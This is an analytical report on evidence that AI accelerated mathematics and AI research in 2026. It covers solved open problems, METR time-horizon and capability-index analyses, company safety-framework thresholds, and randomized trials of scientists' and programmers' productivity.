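Lean can verify that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand it. Torres reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Until someone extracts the ideas, mathematicians have a very important fact but few methods they can use elsewhere. A simple count of solved problems does not distinguish such a proof from one that also provides reusable methods.

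### The main results of 2026

| Problem | Open since | Solved in 2026 | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 20 | Developed the proof with Alpöge |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1934, with a prize since 2000 | September | Found the proof |
| Invariant subspace problem | Mid-20th century | December 2 | Found the counterexample |
| Factoring RSA-260 | 1991 | September 3 | Adapted the software |
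| Factoring RSA-896 | 2001 | September 19 | Adapted the software |

The Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages, which show how quickly AI progressed. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove it but improved a longstanding bound on a related question (Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)). In October, OpenAI published its own model's proof of a weaker version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked that argument. Alpöge's full proof took months of work with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion.

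The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can reach a point where they break down. OpenAI's model proved that it can. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each of which carries a million-dollar prize (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, so the answer no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

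AI's share of the credit is less clear. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using several language models to extend an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Before OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians were sharing rumours about where its proof came from, and the company denied all the allegations.

An operator is a rule for transforming the points of a space. The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved operator on a space with infinitely many dimensions maps some smaller space within it, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

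AI agents have also helped set records for factoring RSA numbers, which means finding the two large primes that were multiplied to make each number. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the primes. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 with an AI agent called Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines.

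The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. RSA-896 takes six or seven times as much computing, according to the standard formula for the running time of the best known method. Six years of hardware improvements could account for most of the increase. These records are good evidence that AI can do difficult engineering quickly, but weak evidence that it has found new mathematics.

### Successes and attempts

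*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains why a list of successes is little help in estimating a success rate. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems the AI tried. They often don't disclose the cost or how much expert mathematicians helped. It can be unclear whether part of a solution was already in the literature, and different models rarely attempt the same problems.

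OpenAI's October release was more informative because it included the number of problems attempted. The company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks the results down, and its percentages give three different success rates.

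| What counts as success | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result, including special cases | 372 | 9 percent |
| Full solution | About 234 | 6 percent |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4 percent |

OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14 others within days, so errors had little effect on the total.

Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still low compared with a mathematician's salary.

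Success rates on different lists of problems are not comparable. In 2025, researchers tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it improved slightly on the best known answer to 23 of them, or 34 percent (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)). Solving an open problem is usually much harder than improving a known answer a little, so OpenAI's 9 percent doesn't mean that AI got worse.

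### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. *Formalization of Erdős problems* reports that in December 2025 the site listed over 1,100 problems, about 40 percent of them solved, which left roughly 660 open. In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom counted 652 open problems.

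The total barely fell, even though AI was solving some of the problems. In May, one system solved nine with Lean-checked proofs (The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026)). The 40 percent figure is rounded, and one percentage point is 11 problems. Bloom can also add problems to the site, which would offset the ones people solve, so a reliable rate requires a fixed list.

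In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom made a list of 68 open conjectures for testing AI models. Bloom picked them from among the hardest and most interesting, and solving any one would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

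The results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), also records solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release.

### Testing whether the rate has changed

Suppose a mathematician fixed a list of problems at the start of 2019. People solved 12 of them in the next six years, or two a year, and then six in 2025 alone. If the rate had not changed, each of the 18 solutions had a one in seven chance of falling in the last year. The probability that at least k of n solutions fall there is

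P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

where p is the last period's share of the total time, here 1/7, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j solutions from n. For k = 6 and n = 18, P is about 3 percent, so the analyst could report a speedup at the usual 5 percent standard. With five solutions in 2025 and the same 12 before, P would be about 8 percent, and the analyst would have to wait. A tripling of the rate can therefore show up within a year, far sooner than a typical change in productivity growth.

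The 68 problems can't be used to estimate the earlier rate of solutions, because Bloom chose only problems that were still open in August 2026. None had been solved before then, so any later solution would look like an acceleration. Bloom's whole collection allows a rough estimate instead. If its average problem was 50 years old in December 2025, and mathematicians had solved 40 percent, they were solving about 1 percent of the open problems each year. At that rate, they would solve about 0.17 of the 68 problems in three months. The actual number was a hundred times higher, even though these problems were unusually hard.

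The rate of solutions may have been rising before AI had much effect. *Formalization of Erdős problems* reports that progress had sped up over the previous two and a half years, as people discovered problems they could solve, and again after the site added a forum in August 2025. But even at ten times the historical rate, we would expect fewer than two solutions in three months.

The 17 solutions are also not independent, since many came out on the same day from the same company. If they amounted to only three separate advances, the historical rate would produce that many by chance less than one time in a thousand. An analyst who assumed both a tenfold higher rate and only three advances could not rule out chance. Those combined assumptions seem too sceptical, because mathematicians were not solving a dozen hard Erdős problems in a single day before 2026.

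### What can distort the count

Uneven attention to problems distorts counts of solved problems the most. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems. Companies have good reason to work on these problems because they are short to state, well known and already collected in one place. Publishing a list of 68 for testing AI attracts still more effort. Some of the measured acceleration may therefore reflect computing power moving to these problems from elsewhere. A fairer estimate would come from secretly drawing a random sample of open problems from ordinary papers and checking a year later how many had been solved.

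A fixed list of problems also shrinks as people solve them, so the number of new solutions can fall even if the rate stays the same. Seventeen solutions in three months is a quarter of the 68 problems on the list, and 13 in the next three months would be about a quarter of the remaining 51. Analysts should therefore track the share of remaining problems that people solve. Even that share will probably decline, because people tend to solve the easiest problems first, and the decline could hide further improvement in AI.

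New problems could replace the old ones, but mathematicians may become less willing to share them. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that people are using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas secret. If they do, public lists will contain a shrinking and unrepresentative share of open questions.

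Some problems listed as open have already been solved. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had solved Erdős problem 1089. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it isn't a new discovery. Epoch AI can rule out that the models it tested saw a known solution in training, because each model's published training cutoff was earlier than any known solution. Nobody can rule out that an obscure older paper contains a proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that fixed testing conditions do not solve this problem.

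Famous problems avoid some of these difficulties, because generations of experts have searched the literature on them. But there are too few for good statistics. People solved three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems between May 2000 and November 2026, two of them in the final year. If the rate had been constant, the chance of this would be about 1 in 240, or 0.4 percent. With one fewer solution that year, the chance would be 7 percent, so a single proof changes the evidence from weak to strong. The calculation also overstates the evidence, because nobody would have chosen that year for the test before seeing the results.

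Longer lists of famous conjectures have their own biases. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that very hard ones attract more notice. Both biases make it hard to tell how quickly mathematicians solved such problems before AI.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture in theoretical computer science, open since the late 1970s, within hours of each other (Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*). A count of solved problems includes this conjecture only once. But if neither company relied on the other's work, the two proofs are better evidence of a general improvement in AI than one would be.

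### Fields that need laboratories or trials

The fixed list and the run of famous results are strong evidence that AI has sped up the solution of well-defined mathematical problems. One would expect this to happen first in mathematics, because a system that writes proofs can make thousands of attempts and use a checker to reject the bad ones with very little effort, while a chemist has to make and test each compound.

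Even if AI could design a drug in a day, the trials would take about eight years. AI could help more by choosing better targets, so that fewer trials failed. Success in mathematics is poor evidence that it can do this, since a proof follows from known axioms, while a drug may fail because of something in the body that nobody has measured.

A mathematical advance may not affect the economy. OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis guarantees that certain fast methods for testing whether a number is prime always work, but Leech and colleagues see no practical value in this because the existing methods are already fast.

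The speedup is more relevant to work where people can easily check an answer on a computer, such as designing algorithms, verifying software and doing calculations in theoretical physics. If the speedup depends on easy checking, these fields should speed up next, and laboratory sciences should lag until experiments become faster or AI can predict their results well enough to replace some of them.

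## The pace of AI research itself

An AI researcher can test many ideas on a computer, without making a compound or recruiting patients. The researcher changes a training method, trains a small model with it and scores the model on a set of problems, often within a few days. AI researchers were also among the first to use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. Companies release new models several times a year, so a better way of doing research can affect published test scores within months.

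If AI speeds up any kind of research, the effect should appear early in AI research itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. By late 2026 there was good evidence of a speedup at one company, Anthropic, but much less agreement about how much of it AI had caused.

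### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. For example, if a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 50 percent of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is eight hours, or one hour if the required success rate is 80 percent.

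The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

Progress can be fast at a steady doubling time, but it speeds up only if the doubling time shortens. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 task update, reports that the group's estimate of the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 when it updated the tasks. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, so the series shows no clear sign of a further speedup during 2026.

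The analysis also suggests that companies' shift of computing into reinforcement learning, rather than AI's help with research, could explain the faster progress. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. Companies can't keep increasing its share of the computing budget for long, so the analysis predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

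The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether they were.

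METR also has to keep finding longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them has no measurable horizon. Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to pay experts to spend days on each one.

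Most of the tasks METR uses to measure AI time horizons are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project. AI does worse on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

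Data from inside AI companies suggest this difference could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 percent success, the same model's benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These results imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes around September 2026.

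Some of the gap may come from the 80 percent standard. If a fifth of the jobs that staff give to AI are impossible for anyone, even a perfect system could only just meet the standard. Naam discusses this objection, but finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmarks. Impossible jobs would explain the slow growth only if they had become more common.

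### Capability indices and the Anthropic assessment

Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because early AI models fail almost everything on it and later ones pass almost everything. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to assign each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The index can then compare two AI models tested on different benchmarks, as long as overlapping scores from other models connect those benchmarks.

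Anthropic keeps its own version of this index that includes unreleased models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). A doubling of the pace was therefore detectable within a year, whereas a one-point acceleration in productivity growth would take nearly two decades to detect.

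The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic could also have been catching up, which would speed up its progress without moving the frontier as much.

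The result also depends on including unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump rather than a faster trend. Internal models are more up to date, but analysts have to treat both periods alike. If they dated recent models from when Anthropic finished them and older ones from when it released them, progress would seem to speed up even if its pace were constant.

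Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This disclosure makes METR's conclusion more credible, but outsiders can't test it yet.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a temperature scale does. If a model's score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, it has improved twice as fast only if each point represents the same amount of improvement. New programming benchmarks on which models improve easily could make the trend line steeper even if progress had not sped up.

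Epoch AI found such a difference between kinds of task in earlier data. Progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies had focused their training. It had not sped up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test, but that series was too short for this to mean much. METR likewise limits its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks.

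### Algorithmic efficiency

Another approach is to measure how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching the same score takes half as much computing as it did last year, efficiency has doubled. In principle, this measure separates progress due to better methods from progress due to bigger budgets, and its unit is easier to interpret than an index point.

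Work published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024 implies that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved roughly every nine months between 2012 and 2023, falling by a factor of about 22,000 in total. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. In small models, all the inventions they could account for produced a combined gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, a design whose advantage over older ones grows with the amount of computing.

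Efficiency and computing are therefore hard to separate. A training method might save half the computing in a small model and nine tenths in a large one. If a company adopts the method and later moves from small models to large ones, its measured efficiency gain will rise from twofold to tenfold without any new invention. If companies build bigger computers at an accelerating rate, some of the resulting progress will look like faster research.

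### More inputs or more output per input

AI companies have been buying more computing and hiring more people, and either would speed up research without any help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

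Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would mean for researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. The calculation treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If each normally grows fourfold a year, capability grows 16-fold. At twice that pace, it grows 16-fold every six months, or 256-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 64-fold, which is three times its usual pace (64 = 4 × 4 × 4).

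Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. Tripling the pace with no extra experiment compute takes nine times as much labour. Using a range of assumptions and allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

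That match is weaker support than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. The tenfold figure also holds only if experiment compute has not grown unusually fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges that assumption. A company whose researchers can suddenly write ten times as many experiments has a strong reason to buy more computing to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

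pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The table applies it to an imaginary company whose software progress has become three times as fast. The company has increased its number of researchers by 50% and tripled its experiment compute.

| | Before | After | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 150 | × 1.25 |
| Experiment compute | 100 | 300 | × 1.64 |
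| Output per unit of combined input | 1 | 1.46 | × 1.46 |
| Pace of software progress | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

The extra staff and computing alone would have roughly doubled the pace (1.25 × 1.64 ≈ 2.05). The remaining factor of 1.46 matches the gain the company would see if AI doubled every researcher's speed, since 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. An analyst who overlooked the extra inputs would attribute the whole tripling to AI and conclude that researchers were working more than seven times as fast.

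As with total factor productivity, the remainder includes everything the analyst didn't measure. It would rise if people devised a better training method without AI. If research problems got harder, it would fall, which would hide some of AI's contribution.

Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased its experiment compute in proportion to AI's effect on its researchers. Under that assumption, 45 percent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI would be due to experiment compute instead. AI's share of the total acceleration would fall from 80 percent to 44 percent, experiment compute would account for 36 percent, and other causes would still account for 20 percent.

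This argument is about what a sensible company would do, not a measurement of what Anthropic did. Chips are scarce, and experiments compete with customers for computing. If each extra unit of computing became much more expensive, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But the interviews offer the argument some support, since one researcher told METR that the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute."

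METR and Tadepalli could both be roughly right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made it worth having, then without AI it would have lost both AI's help and the extra computing, and a figure near 80 percent makes sense. The lower figure is the better guide to how much AI would speed up research with a fixed supply of chips.

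### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

AI research differs from other fields in that its product can do more of the research. The model behind Bloom and colleagues' research productivity shows when this would lead to ever-faster progress. In that model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to effort × A^(−β), where A is the stock of ideas and β reflects how quickly further progress gets harder. If AI does the research, and its effort grows in proportion to A, then

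growth rate ∝ A^(1 − β)

When A has risen fourfold, growth has doubled if β is 0.5 and halved if β is 1.5. If experiment compute is fixed and has Tadepalli's weight of 0.45, the exponent falls to 0.55 − β. With β at 0.5, the same rise in A then speeds up growth by only 7 percent. Whether the feedback is explosive or barely noticeable can therefore depend on the supply of chips.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, and Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. One year of faster progress is too little to estimate β, and a company could avoid a shortage of experiment compute for that long by buying more.

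### What companies could report

Better data on the inputs would settle part of this argument. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Four concern only oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The table lists the ten that could help show how much of the work AI has taken over.

| Metric | Expected effect of automation | Available to outsiders |
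|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Higher scores | Yes, companies often publish them |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | AI alone does best | A few studies |
| Computing needed for a given performance | Faster decline | Outsiders can estimate it |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains | Occasional results |
| AI's part in major research decisions | Larger role | Not usually |
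| Researchers' use of time | Shift between activities | OpenAI publishes some data |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, wider gaps between them | Outsiders can estimate the number |
| Uses of computing | More for running AI inside the company | Outsiders can estimate them |
| Capital share of research spending | Higher share | Rarely |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Longer list | Not usually |

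The capital share is the percentage of all AI research spending that goes to computing. If a company spends $1 billion on staff and $1.5 billion on computing, its capital share is 60 percent. If computing rises to $4 billion and staff spending stays the same, the share rises to 80 percent. That increase could mean that AI agents are doing work people used to do, or that the company has trained one very large model. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing would distinguish the two, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together.

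The number of researchers is easier to find out but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in this number as a sign of automation, but a company whose researchers become more productive may hire more of them, as in the example above.

OpenAI has begun to publish several figures on its own research. Its November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers divide their time, the number of experiments and the company's own capability index. The ratio of agent use to labour costs is close to a capital share but probably more useful, because it excludes the cost of training large models.

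Counts of activity can rise much faster than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. By comparison, METR estimates that the pace of progress has about doubled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

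### Thresholds for the speed of research

Three leading companies include the speed of AI research in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which precautions they will take as their models improve, but they use different standards for it.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe a level at which AI has substantially sped up AI development compared with historical rates. They don't give a multiple, so the company has to judge what counts as substantial.

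OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would judge that this had happened if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists, or if an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, and this pace lasted for several months.

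OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern might do some tasks of that length yet succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person minutes, so neither figure is a good summary of what it can do.

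Anthropic has the lowest numerical threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must observe or expect an improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing or other inputs. A company progressing at three times its old pace could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

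Sarma and colleagues suggest a different kind of trigger, under which governments would rethink their plans once AI had largely automated more than half of AI research. That threshold doesn't correspond to any particular speedup. If AI instantly does five days' worth of the work on a ten-day project, the project takes half as long. But if people used to do the two halves at the same time, automating one of them saves no time.

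Anthropic's threshold has already proved difficult to apply. The public version of the company's August 2026 risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then.

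By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with either view. The estimate's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat with research. If that help had raised the earlier pace, the speedup relative to the time before AI contributed much would be larger than 1.9.

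The second condition leaves even more room for judgement. If AI caused 80 percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. With Tadepalli's 44 percent, it would be about 1.4. Both figures are below two, but as Cotra summarises the policy, the total pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause. Two people who accept the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

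## Experiments, surveys and records of how scientists use AI

An economist can find out within weeks whether AI speeds up a research task, by timing people who do similar work with and without it. Randomly assigning who can use AI also makes it possible to tell whether AI caused any difference in speed. But a faster task does not necessarily lead to a new product, and these experiments have become harder to run because many people no longer want to work without AI.

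### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known experiment is a software trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

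Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent. Tasks actually took about 19 percent longer with AI. Perhaps the programmers noticed that the work took less effort and assumed it had taken less time.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The AI tools were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. The gap between how the programmers thought AI affected their speed and its measured effect is still relevant, because most surveys of scientists rely on the same kind of self-assessment.

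### What METR found later

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the percentage change in time per task when AI was allowed.

| Programmers | Start of trial | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18 | −38 to +9 |
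| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4 | −15 to +9 |

Both later results point to a speedup, but neither rules out no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had started to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks in case they were assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

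Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 percent. If the programmer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to record for the first task. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

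METR has since tried using records of real work. Anthropic let METR and two university laboratories run their own studies on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. METR had Claude estimate how long each programming task would have taken without AI, and compared that with how long the task actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save users more time than older ones.

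Claude's time estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of programmers. But estimates that were all twice the true time would correlate perfectly, and they would make the speedup look twice as large as it was. This error would cancel out in a comparison of two models, but a change in the tasks would still distort the comparison. If people give newer models jobs they would never have done by hand, the estimated savings will include hours that nobody would have spent.

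### A trial with social scientists

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that avoided some of METR's difficulties by randomizing working researchers instead of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that the company recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada from March 2026, of whom 248 already used coding agents. Of the rest, 400 chosen at random received two months of free access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The trial followed them and a control group for six months.

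The scientists with access started 14 percent more empirical projects, but they did not submit or post more papers, and Faisal reports that their work scored no higher on quality. The simplest explanation is that six months is too short. A social scientist may need a year or two to turn a new project into a paper, even if AI speeds up the data cleaning. Another possibility is that AI has made projects easier to start but not to finish.

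The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest rise in papers. Suppose two groups of 400 researchers each average one paper per person in six months, and the number each person writes varies only by chance. The difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of 0.07 papers. The detection rule requires about 2.5 standard errors, so the trial would reliably detect only a rise of about 18 percent or more. Papers could have increased as much as projects did and gone undetected.

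Some people in the control group also used AI. For data analysis, 35 percent of the control group used it, compared with 42 percent of the group with free access. For robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different assumptions, the figures were 28 and 39 percent. The trial therefore measured the effect of easier access to one tool, and the difference between using AI and not using it could be larger.

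Anthropic also found that scientists who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, and that an AI grader rated their work higher. But the randomized comparison found no increase in output or quality within six months. This is a good reason to distrust similar comparisons between adopters and everyone else, although selection may not explain the adopters' whole advantage, since they had used the tools for longer.

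Trials like this will get harder to run. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists in the study rose from 20 percent in March 2026 to 40 percent in October. Soon, the only people available for a control group may be those with the least to gain from AI.

Trials that measure only time or output can miss harm that appears later. In another randomized trial, with 52 programmers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when people used it for explanations rather than to do the work for them. If something similar happens to young scientists, they could save time now but in ten years be slower to spot a wrong result.

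### What scientists say they save

Surveys can cover many more fields than trials, and nobody has to give up AI to take part. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists, 15 million interactions with Google's AI model Gemini, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT collaborated on the work. Scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average by using AI and putting most of that time back into research.

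Seven hours is 17.5 percent of a 40-hour week, close to what METR's programmers thought they had saved in 2025, when they had actually lost time. AI is much better now, so the scientists are probably right that they save some time, but the survey can't establish how much. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have too many frequent users of AI, as Peter Hall notes in Scientific American's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026).

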